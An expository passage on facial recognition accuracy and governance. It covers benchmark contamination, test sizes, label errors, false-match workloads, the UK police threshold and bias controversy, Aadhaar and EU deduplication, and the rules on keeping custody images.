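Dai and colleagues measured the effect on a different set, MS1MV3, because 88.6% of its people also appeared in WebFace42M. They tested the same WebFace-trained network on the full set and on a version that left out the flagged people and merged duplicate labels, leaving 10,102 identities. For each version, they set the threshold to give a chosen false match rate and counted how many same-person pairs scored below that threshold. This is the one-to-one counterpart of a search's miss rate.

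| False match rate | Misses, everyone included | Misses, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller size of the second test does not explain the gap. Twenty random subsets of the same size gave miss rates between 1.24% and 1.87% at the strictest setting.

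Much of the increase comes from the threshold. Training teaches the network to tell apart the people in the training set, so it rarely gives two of them a high score by mistake. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, only the highest-scoring pairs of different people determine the threshold, which was 0.339 with familiar faces and 0.527 with unfamiliar ones. Many true matches score below 0.527. An agency that adopted the lower threshold would miss fewer people, but it would get more false matches than expected from the test.

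Part of the 13.9-fold increase may reflect bad pictures rather than unfamiliar faces. People with poor or wrongly labelled pictures are harder for the audit to flag, so they may be over-represented among those who remain, and they would be hard to match in any test. Random subsets cannot rule this out. The figure also comes from a test in which nearly nine in ten subjects were familiar, so published results on IJB-C are probably less distorted. Two other networks trained on WebFace images showed the same pattern, with 11.3-fold and 6.6-fold increases at the strictest setting. Because the distortion varies between networks, it can mislead a buyer who compares products. One network's apparent 3.2-fold advantage over another shrank to 1.5-fold once the familiar people were removed.

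### How many people a test needs

Even without the familiar people, IJB-C is too small for testing the strictest settings. To measure a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a tester needs enough false matches for a reliable count. A loose convention is at least 10, and a stricter one is 30. IJB-C's official test includes 15.6 million comparisons between different people, which should produce about 15 false matches at that rate.

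Those comparisons are not independent, however. If one man has a face that resembles many others, he can produce several false matches by himself. Dai and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of subjects and measured how much the false match rate varied from one sample to the next. They then calculated how many independent comparisons would vary by the same amount:

effective number = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the measured rate,

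where p is the false match rate. At 1 in 1,000,000 the answer was 2.7 million, so the test should yield only about 2.7 independent false matches. By the loose convention IJB-C can certify a rate of 1 in 100,000, and by the strict one only 1 in 10,000.

A tester can estimate the minimum number of subjects in advance. A group of G people contains G(G − 1) ÷ 2 different pairs, and the number of pairs multiplied by the false match rate has to reach 10 or 30.

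| False match rate to certify | Subjects needed for 10 false matches | Subjects needed for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 448 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,473 | 7,747 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 14,143 | 24,496 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 44,722 | 77,461 |

These are minimums because they treat every pair of people as independent. In IJB-C, the effective number of independent pairs was less than half the total number of pairs. Searches of very large galleries may need the setting in the bottom row. A vendor who quotes an error rate at that setting should be able to show a test with at least tens of thousands of people.

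### Can networks tolerate wrong labels?

Wang and colleagues found that facial recognition networks performed much worse when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones, even with the same number of correct labels. A network trained on their cleaned sample of 1.76 million images from MS-Celeb-1M performed about as well as one trained on all 8.6 million uncleaned images. Developers who accept imperfect labels can cite experiments in which neural networks learned well from very noisy data, including one in which a network learned to sort pictures into ten categories even though wrong labels outnumbered right ones by 20 to 1. Wang and colleagues suspected that errors do more harm when a network must distinguish thousands of people rather than ten kinds of object.

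More recent results suggest that training can tolerate some labelling errors. Chen and colleagues took a 12-million-image subset of WebFace42M and randomly gave some of the images another person's name. Accuracy was 94.37% with the original labels, 94.21% with 5% of them changed, 93.45% with 10%, 90.76% with 20% and 72.01% with 40%. Dias and colleagues found that merging the divided identities in MS1MV3 barely changed accuracy, although the network reached its usual level in about 22% fewer training steps. Some training methods also limit the damage from wrong labels. *Rethinking Robust Representation Learning Under Fine-grained Noisy Faces* (2022) describes one that gives each name several reference arrows, so that a stranger's pictures can be grouped around a separate arrow.

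An error rate of a few per cent in a training set therefore seems acceptable if the errors are random, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often are not. They concentrate among people who look alike, who also cause false matches in a large gallery, and a benchmark average can easily hide them.

Label errors do much more harm in test sets than in training sets. In the unedited MS1MV3, some pictures appear under two names. The software correctly gives such a pair a perfect score, but the test counts it as a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000,000, these few pairs forced the threshold so high that the software missed 99.99% of true matches. After Dai and colleagues merged the duplicates, it missed 33.54%. An agency with little time for checking labels should spend it on the test set.

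### Sampled checks and synthetic faces

Checking a random sample of labels takes little time because the number of labels to examine does not depend on the size of the collection. If 10% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that figure, whether the collection holds 1 million images or 260 million. Checking 1,000 labels at five seconds each takes about an hour and a half. A slower check by two people would still take only days.

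Checking a random sample measures the errors but does not correct them. It is also nearly useless for finding one person listed under two names, because two names drawn at random almost never belong to the same person. Checkers have to look at pairs that the software already rates as similar, as Dai and colleagues did, so they miss duplicates that the software fails to connect.

Synthetic faces avoid the problem of naming, because the label is already known when a program generates several pictures of an invented person. Invented people also cannot appear in a training set of real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) argues that such datasets can give reliable recognition without compromising anyone's privacy, but results vary. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), a network trained on 4 million real WebFace images averaged 97.28%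 across five benchmarks, while one trained on a synthetic set called IDiff-Face averaged 82.87%. Generators also need real faces to learn from, and the components of one generator in that comparison had used 42 million real images.

Synthetic faces are a poor substitute in testing too. Dai and colleagues tested one network on real people it had not seen and on DigiFace-1M, which contains about 100,000 invented people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the network missed 18.52% of the real matches and 66.12% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic test also changed which of two products looked better, depending on the setting. For now, synthetic faces are more useful for adding to a training set than for certifying a system that will search for real people. Certification needs real faces with labels that people have checked.

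### Consent for scraped images

The people in these collections did not agree to be in them. Zhu and colleagues call privacy a primary concern, but the protection they describe is using images that were already public and letting only research groups that sign a licence download them. People whose pictures are public have not necessarily agreed to let them be used to train facial recognition software. Some of the people on a list of 4 million "celebrities" are also probably not famous.

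People also have difficulty withdrawing their pictures. If someone persuades a collection's owner to delete them, the networks already trained on the pictures do not change, and neither do later collections that those networks helped to label. Dai and colleagues report that WebFace42M's website no longer works, so outsiders cannot download a new copy to check their audit. Networks trained on WebFace42M remain in use. Dai and colleagues did not publish the names of the people they found in both sets, because that would link individuals across databases without their consent. This protects those people, but it also means they will not learn from the study that they are in the sets.

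Test sets need thousands of people rather than millions, so their makers can photograph people in person, ask their permission and record their names correctly. Dai and colleagues audited five sets made for testing recognition of masked faces. In the two scraped from the web, they flagged 60.0% and 49.3% of the people as already present in WebFace42M. In the three whose makers had taken the photographs themselves, they flagged between 0% and 0.3%. However, the largest of these three sets has only 1,018 people, fewer than a quarter of the number needed to certify a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

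## Estimating the false matches and setting the threshold

An agency can forecast how many false matches its reviewers will have to check if it knows the size of its gallery, its false match rate and the number of searches it runs. Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce that number, but it also makes the system miss more true matches. British police chiefs raised the threshold for the Police National Database in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about lost leads.

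### Forecasting the checking load

Suppose that a gallery holds N images, that none of them shows the person in the probe, and that the false match rate is f. Each comparison adds f false matches on average, so the average number of false candidates per search is

N × f.

As with the gallery of 1,000, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − f)^N. This is close to 1 − e^(−N × f) when f is very small (e is about 2.718).

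At a hypothetical false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a search of the 19 million images in the Police National Database would return 19 false candidates on average. With 25,000 searches a month, reviewers would have to compare 475,000 pairs of faces. At one minute a pair, that is about 7,900 hours of work, or about 50 full-time staff working 160 hours a month each.

| False match rate | False candidates per search | Chance of at least one | Pairs to check each month | Full-time staff |
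|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 190 | almost 100% | 4,750,000 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | almost 100% | 475,000 | about 50 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.9 | 85% | 47,500 | about 5 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.19 | 17% | 4,750 | about 0.5 |

If a careful comparison took ten minutes, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high. Requiring two people to check each pair separately would double the figures.

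The reviewers' load grows in proportion to both the size of the gallery and the number of searches, so an agency that doubles its gallery has to halve its false match rate to keep the same number of reviewers. In deduplication, which compares everyone with everyone, the load grows with roughly the square of the gallery size. Searches are also increasing. British police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and 291,341 in the year to March 2026, according to police inspectors' figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the inspectorate recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation that has an image.

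### What a cap on the candidate list hides

An agency can avoid lists of 190 faces by capping the candidate list at, say, 20. At the loosest setting in the table, this cuts the monthly load from 4.75 million pairs to 500,000. The cap saves staff time, but almost every search for someone who isn't in the database still returns 20 wrong faces, and they are the hardest of the 190 to reject.

A cap has two less obvious drawbacks. If the cap is 20 and the right person ranks 21st, the reviewer never sees them. And once every list is full, the workload stops growing with the gallery. If the gallery doubles to 38 million images, reviewers still get 20 faces per search, so managers see no change in the workload figures even though the lookalikes have become closer.

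### Where the independence assumption fails

The average number of false matches, N × f, only requires an f that describes the agency's real probes and gallery, even if the comparisons are not independent. The formula for the chance of at least one false match assumes independence, but comparisons in a real gallery are not independent, for several reasons.

Galleries often hold several pictures of the same person, and a stranger who resembles one picture will probably resemble the others. Some probes also produce many false matches because the face is a common type or because the software is poor at separating people of that age, sex or ethnicity. False matches therefore cluster in certain searches. Fewer searches return a false candidate than the formula predicts, but the searches that return any return more on average.

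An agency can therefore use the average to plan staffing, but it should measure the false positive identification rate with real searches.

### What NIST's tests show

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the miss rate and the false positive identification rate as functions of gallery size and threshold, so a vendor's error rate means little unless the vendor also reports both.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises more recent NIST results. In 2025 the best software, searching 1.6 million police mugshots for a match to another mugshot, missed 0.05% of people at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. If comparisons were independent, about 1 in 530 million would produce a false match. At that rate, 25,000 searches a month of 19 million images would give reviewers about 900 false candidates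 a month, or 15 hours' work at a minute each. Human review can therefore be manageable even with a very large gallery, provided that the software is good, the threshold is strict and the photographs are clear.

Kim and colleagues report a 0.13% miss rate for a larger gallery, but this doesn't show the effect of size alone, because it comes from visa and border photographs. IDEMIA Public Security makes the software chosen to replace the one in the Police National Database. In August 2026, the company announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million identities (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026).

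With good photographs, a strict threshold misses few true matches. In March 2026 the best product for comparing pairs of mugshots missed about 1 true pair in 500 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Misses are much more common with poor photographs. When the probes came from a kiosk camera and the gallery held visa photographs, the best mugshot software missed about 1 person in 30, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at about 18 times its error rate on better images. Images from security cameras are usually even harder to match, and NIST's figures are a poor guide to error rates on them.

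### One threshold, unequal error rates

A single threshold produces different false match rates for different groups of people. NIST compares pairs of good-quality photographs and uses country of birth as a rough proxy for race. Among the ten best products, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the false match rate was on average:

- about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans
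- about 4.6 times higher for women than for men
- about 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

For the top product in March 2025, the false match rate was 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Miss rates differed much less.

These are one-to-one results, but they have large effects in searches. Suppose a threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 10 million for one group and 23 times that for another, and the gallery has 1 million faces from each group. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then has about a 10% chance of returning a false candidate from their own group if they belong to the first group, and about a 90% chance if they belong to the second.

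The largest ratios are somewhat uncertain because few people belong to a group as narrow as West African women over 65, and because cameras and labelling errors vary between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The company has a commercial interest, but vendors also see customers' images that NIST does not have.

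A ratio can also exaggerate a very small problem, since two errors in a billion are twice as many as one. But error rates rise steeply when images are poor, and some evidence suggests that the gaps between groups widen too. A police force that searches with camera stills therefore cannot assume its error rates are too low for the ratios to matter.

### The Police National Database test

The Home Office had the National Physical Laboratory test the database's software, a Cognitec product installed in 2021. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers photographed 401 people, mostly from acting and extras agencies, along with some police cadets. They added about 180,000 real custody images to the gallery, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people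 who were not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold depended heavily on its value.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive identification rate | Same rate, Black women | Same rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
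| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In 1,000 searches for people in the gallery and 1,000 for people who are not, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 true matches and prevent 25 searches from returning a false match. Raising it again to 0.90 would lose another 55 true matches and prevent two more searches from returning a false match. For these photographs and this small gallery, 0.85 looks like a better choice than 0.80 or 0.90 unless a miss is much worse than a false lead.

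At the strictest setting, 0.90, the miss rates were also unequal. The software missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people.

In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the gallery whose picture the software returns. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the sex and ethnicity of those people, assuming the probes had the same mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 7% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men made up 29% of the false candidates and 69% of the arrests.

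#### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The real database has 19 million images, about 105 times as many as the test gallery. According to the government's *Summary* of the test, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the 2.7% false-match rate would rise to 94% in the real database if comparisons were independent and everyone were equally likely to cause a false match.

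Doing the same calculation for each of the six groups and weighting the results by arrests gives only about 13%, because most people arrested are white men, for whom the test recorded a rate of 0.0%. The 13% estimate is probably too low, because false candidates tend to come from the same group as the probe, and the real database presumably holds far more white men than the balanced test gallery did.

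Two reasonable calculations from the same test therefore give 13% and 94%. To find out which is closer to the truth, the police would have to run searches for people known to be absent from the full database.

### The threshold rise of 2024

The Home Office published these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

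The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with anything to review to 3,500. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the Council reversed the decision the following month.

Whether the reversal was justified depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Suppose the old threshold was 0.80, the stricter one was 0.90, and police probes were as clear as the test photographs. The software would then have kept about 93% of its true matches. Since at most 14% of searches returned the right person after the change, at most about 15% did so before it. At least another 41% or so of searches would have returned only wrong faces before the change, and the forces would have lost very few correct leads by raising the threshold.

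But police probes are often much worse than the test photographs, so the stricter threshold may also have removed many true matches. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of the lost leads were right. The Council could have obtained a count by running a few hundred searches at both thresholds and following up the candidates that only the looser one returned. Without that count, no one can properly assess the forces' complaint or the critics' case against the reversal.

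Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias. A newer version of the software might have eased this conflict between usefulness and bias. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

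The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. CaraComp reports that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026. If inspectors counted the same way as the Council, that share is higher than before the threshold rise.

### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office responds in the *Summary* that two human checks, first by a trained operator and then by an investigating officer, protect the public from the bias. After the test, police reissued the guidance and reminded users of these checks.

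The test cannot support this defence, because the National Physical Laboratory explicitly left the operators' review out of its evaluation. The inequality would also remain if operators checked everyone's matches equally well. If they rejected 80% of false matches whatever the person's ethnicity, the rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 2% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.02% for white women. Black women would still be about 100 times more likely than white women to cause a false match that survives review. To close the gap, operators would have to be much better at rejecting false matches for Black women, and the Home Office has offered no evidence that they are.

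By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", and the data protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias. A year later, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reported the inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The second check that the Home Office describes therefore did not always work.

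### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 people and a gallery of about the same size. IDEMIA scores comparisons on a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no false matches and no missed matches.

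The more informative comparison is at a looser setting, where both products make mistakes.

| Group | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | IDEMIA, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

At similar overall false positive identification rates, the gap between Black and white women is a factor of about 100 with Cognitec's software and about 3.5 with IDEMIA's. IDEMIA also missed nobody at this setting, while Cognitec missed 1.0%. At least on clear photographs, better software has therefore brought an improvement that moving Cognitec's threshold could not.

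The perfect score does not prove that the system makes no errors. When a tester sees no errors in n independent searches, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 3,914 searches, that is 0.08%, which would rise to about 8% with 19 million images. The uncertainty is wider than this because the searches used only 401 people. None of the probes was a blurred still from a security camera.

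A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec returned false candidates in 1.2% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and in 0.0% of such searches for white people. The National Physical Laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant, but with only 60 Black women in the test, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

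The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in police use in early 2026. In November 2026 the inspectorate still described the existing algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the new one had apparently not replaced it by the time of the inspection. The *Summary* of the IDEMIA test promises that settings will be based on the evidence and their performance monitored, but it also allows police to change the settings nationally as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could therefore press for a looser threshold again.

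### How to choose a threshold

1. **Set a limit on the work.** Five reviewers who each work 160 hours a month can compare 48,000 pairs at one minute each. With 25,000 searches a month, that allows 1.9 false candidates per search. Dividing by 19 million images gives a maximum false match rate of about 1 in 10 million.
2. **Decide what each error costs.** Searches for missing children can have a looser threshold than searches that may lead to an arrest.
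3. **Test with realistic probes and the full gallery.** Volunteers who have never been in custody can supply stills from ordinary security cameras. Any face that the software returns for them is wrong. To measure misses, testers need similar stills of people who are in the gallery.
4. **Break the results down by group.** The agency should set its limit for the group with the highest false positive identification rate, because an average can hide a rate several times higher. It also needs to see how many people from each group the software misses.
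5. **Pick the lowest threshold that meets the limits.** A higher one would lose true matches for no necessary gain. If this threshold misses too many people, the agency needs better software, a smaller gallery or a rule against poor probes. Inspectors found that British users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces in them.
6. **Compare the old and new settings before switching.** Running both on the same searches shows how many true matches the change would lose. It also gives an early view of the effect on reviewers, who may become less alert if they seldom see a wrong face.
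7. **Record the decision and repeat the test.** The record should name the person who chose the threshold and give the expected error rates. A larger gallery, a software update or a new source of probes calls for another test.

Some watchlist tests already follow part of this procedure. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a National Physical Laboratory test that examined differences between groups at three thresholds, each with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images.

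### Signs of a bad choice

The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at the default threshold of 80% and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for law enforcement, but a police force that left the default in place would have had the same problem.

**Every candidate list is full.** Either there is no threshold or it is so low that the cap alone decides what reviewers see.

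**Most searches return a candidate, but few lead to a confirmed identification.** When this happens, reviewers are spending most of their time on wrong faces. Some true matches also go unconfirmed, so the agency should check a sample of the unconfirmed candidates before it raises the threshold.

**The threshold has stayed the same while the gallery has grown.** With most products, the number of false candidates has grown in proportion.

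**The agency changes the threshold after complaints about lost leads, without counting how many of those leads were correct.** A fall from 56% to 14% may mean that the software has stopped finding suspects or that it has stopped suggesting innocent people, and a monthly total doesn't show which.

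## Keeping the stored records correct and lawful

A reviewer can compare two faces correctly and still cause harm if the stored record is wrong. The gallery may hold one person under two names, or a photograph that the police no longer have a right to keep. Someone has to find the people who have enrolled twice and delete the images that should not be kept. The work of deleting images grows in proportion to their number, but finding duplicates becomes laborious much faster.

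### Comparing everyone with everyone

Deduplication compares every person in the database with every other, so the number of comparisons is about half the square of the number of people. For 1.4 billion people, roughly the number enrolled in India's Aadhaar, that is about 10^18 pairs. Even if the system wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion, it would produce nearly a million false duplicates.

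| People enrolled | Pairs | False duplicates at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 × 10^11 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 5 × 10^13 | 50 |
| 100 million | 5 × 10^15 | 5,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.8 × 10^17 | 980,000 |

Ten times as many people means 100 times as many false duplicates. An agency that tests deduplication in a city of 1 million may see none and wrongly conclude that it needs no reviewers.

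Faces alone are not distinctive enough to identify duplicate records in a very large database. NIST's mugshot results imply a false match rate of about 1 in 530 million for the best software, and at that rate, comparing 1.4 billion people with one another would produce about 1.8 billion false duplicates. National schemes therefore combine faces with other biometrics. Identical twins, for instance, look alike but have different fingerprints. If the errors were independent, two methods that each wrongly matched one pair in a million would both wrongly match only one pair in a trillion.

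### How Aadhaar resolves flagged duplicates

UIDAI, which runs Aadhaar, collects ten fingerprints, two iris images and a photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*, software validates the data in each application, staff check its quality, and the system looks for duplicates first in the personal details and then in the biometrics. At the time of that article, the system made more than 700 trillion comparisons a day. Slides by Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, describe the identification stage as a comparison by several algorithms followed by manual review.

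UIDAI published its error rates in 2012, when it had enrolled 84 million people. The system missed 0.035% of duplicates (UIDAI, 2012), and staff manually checked the 0.14% of people it could not uniquely identify. The false positive identification rate was 0.057%, so a million new applicants in a day would produce about 570 false flags. This rate means that 99.94% of new applicants avoided a false flag, but it does not show what share of the flags were wrong. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* misread it as meaning that 99.94% of flagged duplicates were real.

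The rate also rises as the database fills. An analysis from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, applies the usual formula for a single search to the system's specified error rate and concludes that the rate at 84 million people should have been at most 0.0097%. UIDAI's own estimate was about six times higher.

That estimate implies about 7 false matches per trillion comparisons. If nothing had improved since, the false positive rate would reach about 1% at 1.4 billion people, and the system would have wrongly flagged about 6.7 million applicants by then. If 1% of applicants really had enrolled before, about one flag in 20 would be wrong at 84 million people, and nearly half would be wrong at 1.4 billion. Reviewers who had learned early on that a flag almost always meant a duplicate would have to stop assuming so.

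#### People wrongly rejected

An official told Deccan Herald that only about 10% of the people rejected as duplicates were deliberately cheating. Many of the others had enrolled again because they thought it would get them their number sooner. Staff cannot easily tell these people from applicants whom the system has wrongly matched to a stranger.

UIDAI has advised people to enrol again if their applications fail. This helps if the first scan was poor, but it may not help someone whose biometrics resemble a stranger's, because the new application goes through the same comparison. That person needs a reviewer who will look at both people's photographs and documents and has the authority to issue a number. Indian law offers limited protection in the meantime, because someone wrongly rejected at enrolment is not yet an Aadhaar holder. According to an answer given in the Parliament of India,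 organisations must tell Aadhaar holders about other means of identification and may not refuse them a service because they cannot authenticate.

#### Duplicates that got through

By November 2019, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) had cancelled more than 475,000 Aadhaar numbers as duplicates, an average of at least 145 a day over nine years, according to state auditors cited in Moneylife's *Aadhaar Database Continues To Have Faulty Biometrics, Unpaired Documents*. The auditors also found different residents with the same biometric data. In the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, they blamed poor-quality biometrics for some of the duplicates and for later failures to verify people.

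These cancellations are hard to reconcile with the published miss rate. If the system missed only 0.035% of duplicates, 475,000 misses would require about 1.4 billion attempts to enrol twice, roughly one for every number issued. Either the system missed a much larger share in daily use than in the test, or many duplicates never went through a full biometric comparison. Young children are one likely source of such duplicates, since UIDAI does not take fingerprints or iris scans from those under five.

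A missed duplicate never reaches a reviewer, so the manual check could not have caught these cases. The auditors wanted UIDAI to actively look for them. Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* reports that UIDAI has since begun to introduce a new deduplication platform with what it calls next-generation AI. UIDAI should measure both error rates again at the database's current size, using known duplicates collected under ordinary conditions.

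### The EU's multiple-identity detector

The European Union is building a system to find people who appear under different identities in its border, visa, asylum and police databases. The border database alone will store fingerprints and photographs of several hundred million travellers each year, according to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026). When the new system, the multiple-identity detector, finds related records in two databases, it creates a coloured link between them. eu-LISA, the EU agency that develops and runs these databases, explains the colours:

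| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yellow | Possible match that a person must check |
| White | Confirmed as the same person, with a legitimate explanation |
| Green | Confirmed as different people with similar details |
| Red | Confirmed identity fraud or unjustified multiple identities |

A yellow link means that two records are similar in some ways but differ significantly in others, according to a European Commission progress report on EU Monitor. The responsible authority has to check every yellow link. A woman who travelled under her maiden name and later under her married name might cause one, because her fingerprints match but her surname does not. Biometric Update's *EU border agency says biometrics interoperability framework includes robust safeguards* gives the opposite example, in which two people share a name and address but have different biometrics. Better face recognition would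 not remove links of that kind.

The checks are likely to be slow because staff must consult several systems, as another Commission progress report on EU Monitor acknowledges. Detailed European Union rules aim to limit the number of yellow links because of the burden on travellers and authorities, but the passage that explains this aim gives no forecast of the number. Suppose the databases hold records on 300 million people, one in 1,000 has a yellow link and each check takes 15 minutes. The first round of checks would take 75,000 hours, or about 38 years of full-time work for one person, and ten times as long if one in 100 had a link.

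The detector is behind schedule and very unlikely to start by the end of 2026. A 2023 timetable had it starting by the fourth quarter of that year, according to Biometric Update's *EU target for interoperable police border biometrics databases delayed until 2027*. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics interoperability* (2026) reports that in June 2026 eu-LISA was still working on the detector's connection to Eurodac, the asylum database. The founding regulation also provides for a year in which a central EU unit compares the existing records before the detector goes live. Any figure for the number of yellow links will be a guess until that comparison begins.

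Some governments are worried about delays. In comments that the civil liberties group Statewatch published, Romania called for a "pre-launch" so that officers dealing with a traveller would receive any links in time. A border guard with a queue cannot easily investigate whether someone has two identities. People who learn that the detector has linked their records can contact the responsible authority through a web portal, according to the European Commission's *Interoperability* page.

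### Britain's custody photographs

Police in England and Wales may photograph anyone they detain after an arrest. Many of these people never face charges, and courts acquit others. The statute that allows the photographs does not limit how long police may keep them, so forces relied on general guidance about police records.

#### The 2012 ruling

Two people, known in court as RMC and FJ, asked the Metropolitan Police to destroy photographs taken when they were arrested. Neither was prosecuted, and FJ was under 18. In 2012 the High Court found that keeping the photographs breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Use and Retention of Custody Images* (2017), the retention policy did not distinguish enough between convicted and unconvicted people and ignored the stigma of being treated as a suspect.

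The court gave the Metropolitan Police a reasonable time to revise its policy on photographs of unconvicted people, which the judge said should be months, not years. It did not order police to delete the photographs, though later accounts often report that it did. The government took nearly five years to produce its review. Meanwhile, in March 2014, police became able to search the photographs in the Police National Database with facial recognition software, so pictures that had mostly been kept in local files could now connect someone to a crime anywhere in the country.

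#### The 2017 review

By July 2016 the database held over 19 million custody images, more than 16 million of them searchable by face. Many were repeat pictures of the same people. The originals were stored on local police systems, which generally had no link to the courts or the Crown Prosecution Service and could not distinguish convicted people from unconvicted ones. Staff would have had to examine each record by hand to find the images of unconvicted people. The Home Office called this impractical and a poor use of public money.

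It also rejected the rules for DNA and fingerprints, under which police must usually destroy an unconvicted person's data. It argued that most people show their faces in public all the time and that photographs become less useful as people age. The first argument does not account for the database linking a face to a name and an arrest, which a passer-by would not learn from seeing the face.

The Home Office decided instead that people could ask for deletion.

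| Whose image | When they can ask | What the police should do |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, not convicted | When the case ends | Delete, unless there is an exceptional reason to keep it |
| Under 18, not convicted | When the case ends | Delete, unless there is a highly exceptional reason to keep it |
| Adult convicted of a recordable offence (broadly, one that can lead to prison) | Six or ten years after conviction or release | Decide case by case |

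If nobody requests deletion, police should review an unconvicted person's image after six or ten years, depending on the alleged offence. The period restarts if the person comes under suspicion in the meantime. An innocent person who doesn't know they can request deletion may therefore wait at least six years before anyone considers it.

#### The commissioners' reply

Paul Wiles, then the government's biometrics commissioner, warned in 2017 that police forces would apply the rules differently and create a "postcode lottery". Few people used the procedure. By October 2017, 37 forces had received 67 requests, according to a report by the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee. They had decided 48 of these requests and refused 14 of those 48 (29%). The committee called the system unacceptable, partly because unconvicted people may not know they can apply.

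Applicants could also request deletion in the wrong place. Deleting an image from a local system removed it from the national database, but not the other way round. Hearty (2018), in *Lack of automatic custody image deletion ‘unacceptable’*, points out that several forces might hold records of the same person.

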